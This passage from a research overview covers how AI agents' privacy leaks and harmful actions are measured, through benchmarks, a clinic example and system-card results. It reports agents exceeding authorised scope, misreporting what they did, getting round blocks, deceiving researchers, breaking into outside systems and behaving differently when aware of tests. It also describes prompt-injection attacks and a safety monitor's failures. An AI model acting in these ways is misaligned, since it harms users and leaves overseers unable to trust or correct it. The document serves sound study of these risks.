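Data law sets a much lower threshold for reporting. The clinic may have to report one misdirected biopsy result, while a company can lose its entire product catalogue to an agent without having to tell any public authority. The GDPR also requires organisations to tell victims in serious cases, which none of the AI incident rules in the table do. This makes some sense, because leaks are harder for victims to spot than harmful actions.

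The two areas of law overlap when an agent destroys personal data, because the GDPR's definition of a breach includes destruction. In Europe, the gap therefore mainly concerns business records, code and money. Even within that gap, hospitals, energy companies and other essential services must report severe disruptions under the NIS2 cybersecurity law, whether or not AI was involved.

### Does the law need new rules for agents?

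One argument for new rules is that existing law leaves too many victims without compensation. The EU's Product Liability Directive excludes business data and purely financial losses, and contracts often cap compensation for other losses. A victim may also struggle to learn whether the fault lay with the model, the tool, the hosting company or the person who wrote the instructions. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy supported AB 316 but called it a small step, and argued that the state should build a full liability regime for AI. In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, then withdrew it in 2025.

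There is also a case for requiring companies to report data losses caused by AI agents. The public knows about the PocketOS and Replit deletions because the owners of the data chose to write about them. With mandatory reporting, researchers could start to estimate how often agents cause such losses, and other companies could learn from the mistakes.

People who think existing law is enough can point out that courts have had little trouble finding someone responsible. The 1999 contract rules already treat software as its owner's tool, and Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot failed without any special statute. Companies can also fix problems without new laws, as Railway did after the PocketOS deletion. A special rule for agents would need a definition of "agent", which would be hard to write and soon out of date. The rule could also treat similar cases differently for no clear reason,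 such as the PocketOS deletion and the one that another Railway customer made without a rogue agent.

That last objection is a good argument against rules limited to agents, but not against every new rule. Existing law assigns responsibility fairly well but is worse at compensating victims and exposing failures. A duty to report large, unrecoverable losses of data could apply whether a person, a script or an AI agent caused them, so it would not need to define an agent. The 36-hour reporting rule for American banks already works much like this.

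## How is the risk of disclosure measured?

Data protection law may require the clinic to assess the risk to patients before it starts using its assistant, but the clinic can't learn from incident reports how often such an assistant leaks private information. Researchers estimate this by giving agents invented private data and tracking where it goes. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, found that agents that finished nearly every task still sent private information to the wrong person in 32 to 94 per cent of tasks, depending on the agent. Those rates are high partly because the tasks were chosen to cause leaks, and no single percentage describes the risk well.

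### The basic test

A tester fills a mock mailbox, calendar and files with invented records and gives the agent an ordinary job. The tester also lists the people who may learn each sensitive fact *f*, usually without showing the agent the list. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) calls this list an allow-set, A(*f*). If *f* is Maria Holt's biopsy result, A(*f*) might contain only Holt and Dr Lind, and the agent fails if it sends the result to anyone else. The job has to be possible without such a disclosure, because otherwise the agent could pass only by abandoning the job.

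The tester then has to check every place where data can leave. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) list these places as the queries an agent writes, the results it retrieves, the arguments it passes to tools, its messages to other agents, its memory and its final answer. If the clinic's assistant told the receptionist only that it had contacted six patients, a tester who read just that reply would miss a message to one patient that named another patient's illness.

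*AgentLeak* (2026) measured this problem in teams of agents. In 2,076 of 4,979 runs (41.7 per cent), sensitive data leaked into messages between agents or into memory, but not into the final answer. This figure is a share of runs, although the paper calls it the share of violations that a check of the final answer misses. Some of these runs may not have caused a disclosure harm, since a note in an agent's memory may never reach anyone who shouldn't see it.

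The first tests of this kind were simpler. ConfAIde, from 2024, tested models on short written scenarios, with tasks such as judging how sensitive some information was or summarising a meeting. PrivacyLens, from the same year, simulated jobs that used tools, but it supplied all the background in advance and scored only the last action. Newer tests require the agent to find the information itself over many steps.

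### Three numbers that belong together

The disclosure rate is the share of test sessions in which the agent reveals at least one thing the policy forbids. The number of fields per leaking session, such as a name or a diagnosis, shows how much gets out when something does. Task success is the share of sessions in which the agent finishes the job. Suppose the clinic tries three assistants, each for 100 sessions:

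| Assistant | Disclosure rate | Fields per leaking session | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | None | 0% |
| Second | 20% | 1 | 95% |
| Third | 10% | 8 | 95% |

The first assistant has a disclosure rate of zero because it refuses every request. The third leaks half as often as the second but discloses 80 fields in total, compared with the second's 20.

Even these three numbers don't show how often an assistant does the job without leaking. If it finishes 60 per cent of jobs and leaks in 30 per cent of sessions, it could be finishing anywhere from 30 to 60 per cent of jobs without a leak, depending on how many of the leaks occur in successful sessions. Leaks usually do occur in successful sessions. Staab and colleagues found that 86 to 92 per cent of leaks came on steps where the agent had done what the user wanted. A tester should therefore report the share of jobs finished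 without a leak directly.

When an agent can ask the user for permission, evaluations should also measure how often it asks. Staab and colleagues designed a method that makes an agent plan each disclosure before acting. With GPT-5.4, 70 per cent of task sequences had no leak and were at least moderately useful. The figure rose to 98 per cent when the researchers counted disclosures as proper if a simulated user had approved them. But the agent asked for approval on 89 per cent of steps, and the simulated user agreed to almost everything.

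### What newer models do

Guo and colleagues built 936 tasks across 11 applications, including email, calendars and chat. In one task, a human resources employee asks the agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, and the agent includes a background-check record that the manager should not see. The table gives results, in per cent, for five of the 12 combinations of model and agent software.

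| Model and software | Tasks finished | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1 | 32.5 | 46.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4 | 36.9 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7 | 43.6 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4 | 79.3 | 96.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0 | 94.4 | 98.2 |

Claude Opus 5 leaked in 11 percentage points more tasks with OpenClaw than with Claude Code, so the leak rate depends on the software around the model. Repeating a task also turns up leaks that a single run misses. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 leaked at least once in five runs on 46 per cent of tasks. If each run had an independent 32.5 per cent chance of a leak, that figure would have been 86 per cent (1 − 0.675⁵). The leaks therefore cluster in certain tasks, and a tester learns more from new tasks than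 from repeats.

Agents protected facts that look secret much better than facts that are sensitive only in context. On average, they leaked credit card details 17 per cent of the time and social security numbers 29 per cent, but booking details 77 per cent and personal preferences 85 per cent. This is a problem for the clinic, because an appointment with an oncologist is sensitive but looks like an ordinary booking.

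These rates are useful for comparing agents under pressure, but none of them predicts how often an agent leaks in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues reworded requests in ways that encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing, and then kept only the tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked.

Staab and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 986 sequences of about six tasks each, with new emails and notes arriving between tasks. Depending on the model, 68 to 90 per cent of tasks had no leak, but only 13 to 53 per cent of whole sequences had none. The drop is close to what independent tasks would produce. If a model avoids leaks in 89.5 per cent of tasks, it would get through six in a row without one about 51 per cent of the time (0.895⁶ ≈ 0.51).

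Staab and colleagues tested a general instruction to protect the user's privacy on three models, and it hardly helped. The share of clean steps changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and it fell for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Does a written rule stop the leak?

In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (August 2026), Dong, Lu and colleagues tested much more specific rules. They asked five models to prepare a tool call for a product offer. The model could see an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. The offer did not need these details and the test's policy forbade passing them on, but the tool call had fields where they would fit. In most sessions, the model also read a memo, of the kind an outsider might plant, that presented the details as required for the job.

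The experiment combined six levels of pressure, from no memo to a claim of special authority, with four levels of privacy rule. The first level had no rule, the second was a general instruction to use as little data as possible, and the third prohibited the four details by name. The fourth added that the prohibition applied to this purpose and destination and overrode any memo. Each model ran one session per combination, for 24 sessions per model and 120 in all. The table gives the number of sessions, out of six in each cell, in which the model copied at least one of the four details into the tool call.

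| Model | No visible rule | General rule | Named details | Strictest rule | All 24 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 20.8% |
| All models | 66.7% | 60.0% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 50.0% |

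The rate fell from 66.7 per cent with no visible rule to 26.7 per cent under the strictest one. The first figure measures compliance with a policy the models had never seen, so the fall from 60.0 to 26.7 per cent is probably the fairer comparison. The general rule made little difference here too. When a model leaked, it usually disclosed most of the profile, with an average of 3.25 of the four details per leaking session.

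The two DeepSeek models account for most of the improvement. Both leaked in every session with no rule and in none under the strictest rule, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in four sessions out of six in both cases. With only six sessions, a model that leaks 39 per cent of the time would still show no leaks about once in 20 tries.

Claude Haiku 4.5's low rate is also doubtful. The researchers' software could read a tool call in only 14 of its 24 replies and counted the other ten as clean. Among the readable replies, the rate is 5 in 14, or 36 per cent. Dong and colleagues report no task success rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the low rate comes from Haiku protecting the data and how much from its failure to produce a usable call.

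The profiles were synthetic, all the sessions used one task, and the researchers captured each tool call before it could run. The experiment therefore measures what models try to send, which a later check could still have blocked. The results are a good reason to inspect tool arguments. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions, but their replies never mentioned making an exception to a rule, so searching the replies for an admission would not have revealed the leaks.

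### A form that asks for too much

*GapLeak* (November 2026) tests what agents do when a web form requires information the user hasn't supplied. For example, the user asks the agent to return a product but leaves the order number out of the summary they provide. The number is in the user's account, next to billing details and old support messages. A person might leave the box empty or ask someone, but an agent may search the account and read a good deal of private material in the process. The form also has optional boxes, with friendly notes suggesting that extra details would help. The page contains no hidden instructions.

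The researchers ran six main models in three web-agent frameworks, the software that lets a model operate a browser. The tasks were a job application, a product return, a travel booking and a medical intake form, with ten runs for each available combination. They report unauthorised disclosure of about 37 per cent, which is an average of two scores rather than a disclosure rate. Both scores are calculated only over completed tasks. The first, 36.2 per cent, combines how many kinds of the user's own private information the agent submitted with how sensitive they were. The second, 38.6 per cent, is the share of available details about other people, such as relatives, that the agent submitted.

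The paper's count of clean successes gives a clearer picture:

| What the user's summary contained | Tasks finished | Tasks finished with no unauthorised disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the form required | 59.1% | 31.1% |
| Everything except one required item | 41.1% | 10.3% |

When the summary lacked one item, about three in four completed tasks involved unauthorised disclosure. About half did even when the summary was complete, so the form's friendly notes are part of the cause. In a smaller test of one framework, with a plain form and a complete summary, agents finished 83 per cent of tasks and made no unauthorised disclosures.

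A disclosure score based on completed tasks can mislead. The Agent-E framework scored zero for disclosing the user's own information in the travel bookings it completed, but it completed only 10 per cent of them and disclosed something in 26 per cent of all its attempts. On the job application, three models recorded no disclosures because they made up an email address instead of looking for the real one.

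The researchers also tried having a separate model, GPT-5.5, check each form just before submission. It compared each box with the user's summary and emptied any optional box whose contents did not come from the summary. In tests with three models and one framework, this cut the score for the user's own information from 32.4 to 1.2 per cent and the score for other people's from 43.9 to 1.4 per cent, while task success stayed at 65 per cent. A strict written instruction did worse. It raised the share of clean successes from 10 to 23 per cent, but agents then finished only about 30 per cent of tasks.

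The check does not cover required boxes. GPT-5.4 sometimes put an employer's name in a required box about work experience, and the check did not stop it. A dishonest website could exploit this gap by marking every box as required. The check also runs after the agent has read the private material, so it can't prevent a leak by another route.

### Facts that are harmless until someone joins them

The scores so far mostly count particular facts that an agent sent, but a recipient can also infer a fact that nobody sent. In a pilot test by Staab and colleagues, an agent circulated a meeting agenda that mentioned procedural deviations and remedial action. The agenda was enough to reveal the confidential audit behind the meeting to the manager under review, even though it never referred to the audit and a search for the word "audit" would have found nothing.

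Inference is hard to measure because an agent's output varies even when its input stays the same. In a second experiment, Dong and colleagues changed only the customer's income and looked for changes in the offer. Nearly every pair of tool calls with different incomes differed, but so did every pair with the same income. Without the same-income pairs, the differences could have been mistaken for a large effect of income. The product tier, where income would have mattered, never changed, and the test found no hidden influence.

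Lahjouji and Colaco distinguish inference, which draws on a single answer, from composition, which combines several answers that are each acceptable alone. Suppose the clinic's assistant tells a caller that Holt comes in every third Tuesday, and later tells the same caller that the clinic uses Tuesdays for chemotherapy. Neither answer gives her diagnosis, but together they suggest that she has cancer. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) builds test cases in which a sensitive conclusion can be reached only by combining at least two tool results. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) does the same for teams of agents that each hold a different piece of information, harmless by itself.

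The pieces can also arrive weeks apart. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented 288 histories in which several sessions together linked a person to a sensitive service, a place and a date, though no single session did. A model then did an ordinary task that didn't require the link, such as writing to a letting agent about a payment date. The researchers graded each answer from A0, which mentions none of the pieces, to A4, which states the whole link. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three answers reached A4.

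With six different memory systems, the model disclosed the link in 5.9 to 13.9 per cent of cases. The rate was 22.9 per cent when it could read the full history and zero when it had no history. Lower rates don't necessarily mean better protection, because some memory systems had lost part of the information. In the system with the lowest rate, all the pieces reached the model in only 60 per cent of trials. The main tests used a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, which completed no more than about a fifth of the tasks with any of the memory systems. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often the leading models would disclose the link.

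Searching for sensitive words isn't enough, because a further test found that the connection between records was largely what revealed the secret. When the researchers removed the shared names and codes that connected the records but left the service, place and date visible, disclosure with one memory system fell from 15.0 to 1.9 per cent of cases.

Memory can also lead users to reveal more. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) used simulated conversations to compare support agents with and without access to their records of earlier sessions. Agents with memory tended to repeat or assume personal details, and the simulated users confirmed them or didn't correct them, so even the agent's guesses could end up in the record. With memory, someone could correctly infer a larger share of personal details from the record, and the gap widened over the sessions. A test can't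 detect this effect if the agent starts each session without records of earlier ones.

In June 2026, Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tested how an agent handles information across databases, documents, tools, memory and messages to other agents under one privacy policy. An agent could pass a separate test for each of these and still read a diagnosis from a database, save it in memory and send it to another agent a week later. Guo and colleagues have since covered more applications, with rules based on seven privacy laws, but they score each task separately.

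### How bad is one leak?

A disclosure rate counts a session that leaks a postcode the same as one that leaks a biopsy result. *GapLeak* partly corrects for this by giving each kind of information a weight from 1 to 5. For the product return, order history and delivery details each have a weight of 2, loyalty preferences 3, support messages 4 and billing details 5, for a total of 16. The score for the user's own information is the average of breadth (the share of kinds disclosed) and severity (the disclosed kinds' share of the total weight). An agent that reveals order history and delivery details gets (2/5 + 4/16)/2, or 32.5 per cent. If it reveals billing details and support messages instead, it gets (2/5 + 9/16)/2, or 48.1 per cent.

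Those weights don't depend on who receives the information or how many people it concerns. The clinic could make a rough score of its own by multiplying three numbers:

- sensitivity, from 1 for a fact that is already public to 5 for a diagnosis
- recipient, from 1 for someone with a duty of secrecy who reports the mistake to 5 for the general public
- the number of patients whose information got out

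Suppose the assistant emails Holt's biopsy result to another patient. The result's sensitivity is 5, and the recipient might score 4, since he has no duty of secrecy and may live in the same town. One patient is affected, so the score is 5 × 4 × 1 = 20. If the receptionist had seen the result instead and kept it to herself, the score would be 5 × 1 × 1 = 5.

Multiplying the scores becomes unreliable when the number of patients changes. If the assistant sent the same man the names and times of six routine appointments, with a sensitivity of 2, the score would be 2 × 4 × 6 = 48. That is more than twice the score for the biopsy result, though most people would probably think the biopsy leak was worse. The scales rank leaks, but a 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 2. The clinic would do better to record the three numbers separately, as 5, 4 and 1 for the biopsy leak, and have a person compare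 them with those for other leaks.

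## How is the risk of harmful action measured?

A tester can often find a leak by searching the agent's text, but that text may not reveal a harmful action, such as wrongly cancelling an appointment. To measure action harm, the tester has to compare the system the agent worked on before and after the run and know which changes the user authorised. Such tests show that capable agents often complete a task but cause damage along the way. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave four leading coding agents harmless requests. The agents completed 95 per cent of the tasks, but completed only 37 per cent without causing the damage being tested for.

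### One test at the clinic

Suppose Maria Holt has a treatment session every Thursday for six weeks, and the receptionist asks the assistant to cancel this Thursday's session. A tester can try the request in a sandbox, which in this case is an isolated copy of the booking system filled with invented patients.

1. The tester saves the starting state, with all six sessions booked.
2. The tester writes down what the request authorises, which is one change, to this Thursday's session.
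3. The assistant finds the session. The booking system stores the six sessions as a series, and the assistant gives the cancelling tool the number of the series instead of the number of the session.
4. The tool cancels all six sessions and reports success.
5. The assistant replies, "I've cancelled Maria Holt's session this Thursday."
6. The tester saves the final state and compares it with the first.

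| Record | Before | Authorised result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt, this Thursday | Booked | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| Holt, the next five Thursdays | Booked | Booked | Cancelled |
| All other patients | Booked | Booked | Booked |

The reply is true, so anyone who graded only the reply would pass the assistant. A program that checked only this Thursday's session would pass it too.

Let *D* be the set of changes the assistant made during the run, *G* the set the job requires and *P* the set the user permits. The assistant has done the job if *G* ⊆ *D*, and it has made no unauthorised change if *D* ⊆ *P*. Here *G* and *P* each contain one cancellation and *D* contains six, so the assistant passes the first test and fails the second. The second test resembles Li and Zhao's restraint condition but compares effects instead of powers.

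The tester can't work out *P* from the calendar, because the same six cancellations would have been correct if the receptionist had said that Holt was stopping treatment.

The final state can also fail to show harm, for instance if the assistant rebooked the five sessions after Holt had already received the cancellation notices. The tester therefore also needs a log of the tool calls. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their test, which checks only the final state, would miss a permission that an agent widened and later restored.

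### Three early tests

Earlier tests of agents mostly measured things other than the risk of harmful action. The three best-known tests of this risk differ in who intends the harm and how the tester detects it.

| Test | Who wants the harm | How the tools work | What decides whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolEmu | Usually nobody | A language model invents their results | Another language model |
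| AgentHarm | The user | Simple stand-ins | Written criteria, partly applied by a model |
| AgentDojo | An outsider who plants instructions | Simulated programs that keep a state | Code that checks the state |

ToolEmu lets a tester try out a dangerous tool without building it, but there is no real calendar to inspect afterwards, so the result depends entirely on the judging model. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found commercial models too unreliable to judge the safety of whole runs and replaced them with fixed rules, such as checking whether the agent had sent the user's account balance to the attacker's address.

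AgentHarm tests for misuse. The user asks for something criminal or abusive, and the agent passes if it refuses. The test can't detect a mistake like the cancelled series, because the receptionist wanted nothing harmful. Researchers still use it, usually alongside harmless requests that show whether an agent refuses everything. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), for example, ran 101 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests from AgentHarm in November 2026.

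Like InjecAgent, AgentDojo tests prompt injection, but its tools share a working environment, so a payment changes the simulated bank balance. A later test, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (2025), used five multi-agent systems and 238 harmful actions. Some attacks came from planted text and others from a hostile agent inside the system. The attacks succeeded between 40 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

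### Tests with no attacker

In 2026, researchers built several tests in which nobody intends harm. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reworded harmless instructions until an agent operating a computer did something damaging. They used language models to rate the rewordings and the harms. Chen and colleagues adapted the idea to coding agents and used programs for the final scoring.

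The researchers began with 200 harmless programming tasks, each with an existing test for whether it had been completed. One model attempted a task, then a second model slightly changed its wording and wrote a program to detect one particular harm. If the first model completed the reworded task and also caused the harm, the researchers kept the reworded task as a candidate. Otherwise, the second model tried again, for up to five attempts in total. This produced 1,046 candidates, and the researchers kept the 150 that two judging models rated highest.

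In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of a source file to another file and renumbers the lines. The reworded version also requires that running the script again not add the same contents twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying the source file after copying it. The merged file was correct, but the user had never asked the agent to change the source file.

Four newer models, none of which had helped to build the test, then attempted all 150 tasks. The figures are percentages of all tasks.

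| Model | Finished | Finished, with the harm | Finished, without the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7 | 72.0 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3 | 56.2 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3 | 53.7 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3 | 50.7 | 44.7 |

Of the four models, Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks and did the most damage, so ranking them by task success would have put the most harmful model first.

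Like the rates from the leak tests, these rates don't carry over to ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks on which a weaker model had already caused harm. Some of the harms are also debatable. Three people reviewed a sample of 25 tasks, and a majority agreed that 21 were realistic requests with an unintended harm that the program detected correctly. However, each program checks for a single harm and would miss any other damage the agent did.

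Chen and colleagues also describe several related tests from 2026. OverEager-Bench searches an agent's tool calls for actions beyond the request. SABER checks the changed state of a project for violations. UnderSpecBench gives agents vague instructions for running software systems, and ClashBench measures whether an agent finishes its job by disrupting another job already in progress.

Comparing states can miss harm caused by a change the user requested. *SEAM* (2026) tests for this with everyday dangers, such as allergies and medicines that are unsafe together, which the agent can recognize only by combining two harmless-looking facts. Suppose the clinic's assistant orders the antibiotic the receptionist named, but the patient's allergy to it appears on another screen. The only change is the one she asked for, so *D* ⊆ *P* holds even though the patient is in danger. To catch this, the tester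 has to decide in advance that the order is harmful.

### The Owner-Harm study

Testers can also use these benchmarks to evaluate the safety software around an agent. Zhang and Jiang did this in *Owner-Harm* (April 2026) and got very different scores for the same software on two tests.

Owner-harm is harm to the organisation that deploys the agent, whether through a leak or through an action. If *s*₀ is the state before the agent acts, *s*′ the state afterwards and *U* the value of a state to the owner, owner-harm occurs when *U*(*s*′) < *U*(*s*₀) and one of the agent's actions helped to cause the change. Under this definition, if a clinic deploys the agent, harm to its patients counts only to the extent that it also harms the clinic.

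The software, called Nous, has four layers:

- 46 fixed rules block actions that match known dangerous patterns.
- A filter lets trivial actions through, mainly to save money.
- A language model judges the remaining actions three times, and the majority decides.
- Six more fixed rules inspect files and sequences of tool calls for signs of an attack that no single call reveals.

On AgentHarm, Nous caught all 176 harmful scenarios and raised no false alarms on 176 harmless ones. On AgentDojo, it stopped 4 of the 27 planted tasks (14.8 per cent), while the fixed rules alone stopped one. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 5.9 to 32.5 per cent, because there were so few tasks. Nous let 95 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks go ahead.

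Zhang and Jiang trace the gap mainly to the 46 rules, which they derived from AgentHarm. The rules check for things like dangerous commands and suspicious file names, while AgentDojo's attacks use tools for sending money and email. Software can't distinguish a payment to a thief from any other payment without information about whom the user meant to pay.

The paper also breaks down the AgentDojo results by type of harm, but the breakdown is unreliable because the text assigns eight tasks to financial harm, while the table lists ten.

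#### What the control showed

To test whether the AgentDojo attacks were harder to recognise, Zhang and Jiang asked a general-purpose model, Qwen-turbo, whether each action could harm the user, without preparing it for either test. It flagged 110 of the 176 AgentHarm scenarios (about 63 per cent) and 16 of the 27 AgentDojo tasks (59 per cent). It also wrongly flagged 16 per cent of AgentHarm's harmless scenarios. Because the two detection rates were so close, Zhang and Jiang concluded that the AgentDojo attacks were not inherently harder to spot and that Nous's rules had failed to generalise.

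The comparison was not quite fair to Nous. For AgentDojo, the general model read a description of the planted instruction's goal, while Nous had to judge the tool call. "Send the user's savings to the attacker" is much easier to object to than a payment with an unfamiliar account number. The control supports the narrower point that Nous's rules fitted one set of tools, but it doesn't show that Qwen-turbo would stop four times as many attacks in real use.

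Zhang and Jiang then tried adding the user's request to Nous's input. In a pilot of 12 AgentDojo tasks, the detection rate was 8.3 per cent (one task), lower than before. They suggest the software needs an explicit step for comparing the request with the action. That may be right, but 12 tasks are too few to tell.

#### The authors' own scenarios

Zhang and Jiang also wrote 300 harmful and 150 harmless scenarios. They call the first three layers the gate, and the table shows how many of the harmful scenarios it caught.

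| Category | Scenarios | Caught by the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Credential leak | 28 | 100% |
| Privacy exposure | 28 | 100% |
| Infrastructure exposure | 50 | 100% |
| Leak of trusted business information | 28 | 89.3% |
| Unauthorised autonomy | 50 | 70.0% |
| Asset destruction | 28 | 64.3% |
| Exfiltration through permitted tools | 28 | 57.1% |
| Hijacking of the agent | 60 | 43.3% |

The fourth layer raised the figure for hijacking to 93.3 per cent and the total from 75.3 to 85.3 per cent. It made no difference to the other categories.

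The differences in the table are more likely to reflect how easily the gate can recognise harm in a tool call than whether the harm is a leak or destruction. The gate did worse on exfiltration through permitted tools, which is a kind of leak, than on asset destruction. A password in a tool call is easy to recognise, while an ordinary-looking email or deletion is harmful only because of who receives it or what it removes.

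None of these figures comes from an independent test. The scenarios came from the same author as Nous, after several rounds of tuning, and Zhang alone labelled all 450. Zhang and Jiang acknowledge this and call the set diagnostic. The results show that the software learned the categories its author had in mind, which is useful for finding weak spots but not for predicting how it would perform elsewhere.

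They also ran Nous beside an older rule-based system for more than 11 days, covering 30,204 tool calls. Nous flagged 157 calls that the older system had allowed, and wrongly blocked four. The developer again checked a sample of the flagged calls, and could see Nous's verdicts while doing so.

### What developers report about their models

Developers publish some test results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is particularly useful because it scores leaks and harmful actions in the same set of tests. The model works in realistic office programs for email, messaging, project management and sales. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each task has a safe solution.

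OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions for when the model should stop and ask the user. Users get the policy by default. These are the rates of bad outcomes, in per cent, for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, published at Astra's launch on 3 September. OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests later that month.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
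|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised external message | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Weakened security | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The policy reduced unauthorised transactions much more than data exfiltration. It cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about 80 per cent but its data exfiltration by only 38 per cent, and it did not reduce Astra's exfiltration. A purchase is an obvious moment to ask for approval, but a leak may happen in the middle of a permitted message, where nothing prompts the model to ask.

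Astra took no destructive actions with or without the policy. Sol also took none once it had the policy, so the test does not distinguish the two models on destructive actions when both have it.

Other tests in the card measure what a model does after it is blocked. In one, a second model had just rejected a command as unsafe, and Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs and Astra in none. In another, the block came from the work environment, such as an "access denied" error, and Sol looked for a way round it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. OpenAI notes that these situations were mostly low-stakes and lacked the safeguards that surround the model in normal use.

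OpenAI also had Astra redo internal programming tasks and searched the results for misbehaviour. Astra received about 53 per cent fewer of the more serious flags than Sol. It still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave an automated job broader permissions than the task needed.

In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI reported that the model had 74.7 per cent fewer unintended outcomes than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on an internal test. These outcomes include deleting data and sharing a dashboard too widely. OpenAI used the test while training Astra, so the comparison may well favour Astra.

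Anthropic reported in its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity showed signs of awareness that the actions were transgressive. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the newer model refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Refusal rates measure resistance to misuse, so they are little help in predicting whether the model will delete the wrong folder during a legitimate task.

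### The model OpenAI withheld

A developer has already withheld a model because of test results about authorisation. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

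*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. The new model was supposed to be much better at working without human help.

The two weaknesses are worse together. A user can try to repair the damage when an agent exceeds its authority, but may not know there is any if the agent's report is also wrong, as when the receptionist received a reassuring message while five appointments were missing. The case also shows that a good score for one model doesn't guarantee a good score for the next, since Sol did much worse than GPT-6 Astra, which had come out less than four weeks earlier.

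### How much does a clean score prove?

A series of tests with no failures can't rule out a rare disaster. Suppose the true chance of a wrongful deletion is *p* per request. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. If the clinic runs 300 tests and sees no wrongful deletions, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, or about one deletion a day at 100 requests a day. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, the clinic would need about 300,000 tests with no wrongful deletions.

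Anthropic had to search on a much larger scale to find a few serious incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. Anthropic found the fourth among transcripts that this scan had missed, then searched a broader selection of about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

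Most of those runs gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar, so four in 481 million is not a usable rate. When the opportunity exists, the rate can be high. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, Claude Mythos 5 overstepped its task in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Results from simulated settings are harder to interpret because they may overstate or understate the risk. In the four break-ins, the test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if told that the targets were real. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in real use.

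Anthropic's own audit suggests that recognising a test affects what its models do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32 per cent of those for Claude Opus 5, a judging model linked internal signs of test awareness to a choice the audited model made. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If it makes the model more careful, the tests understate the risk of harmful action.

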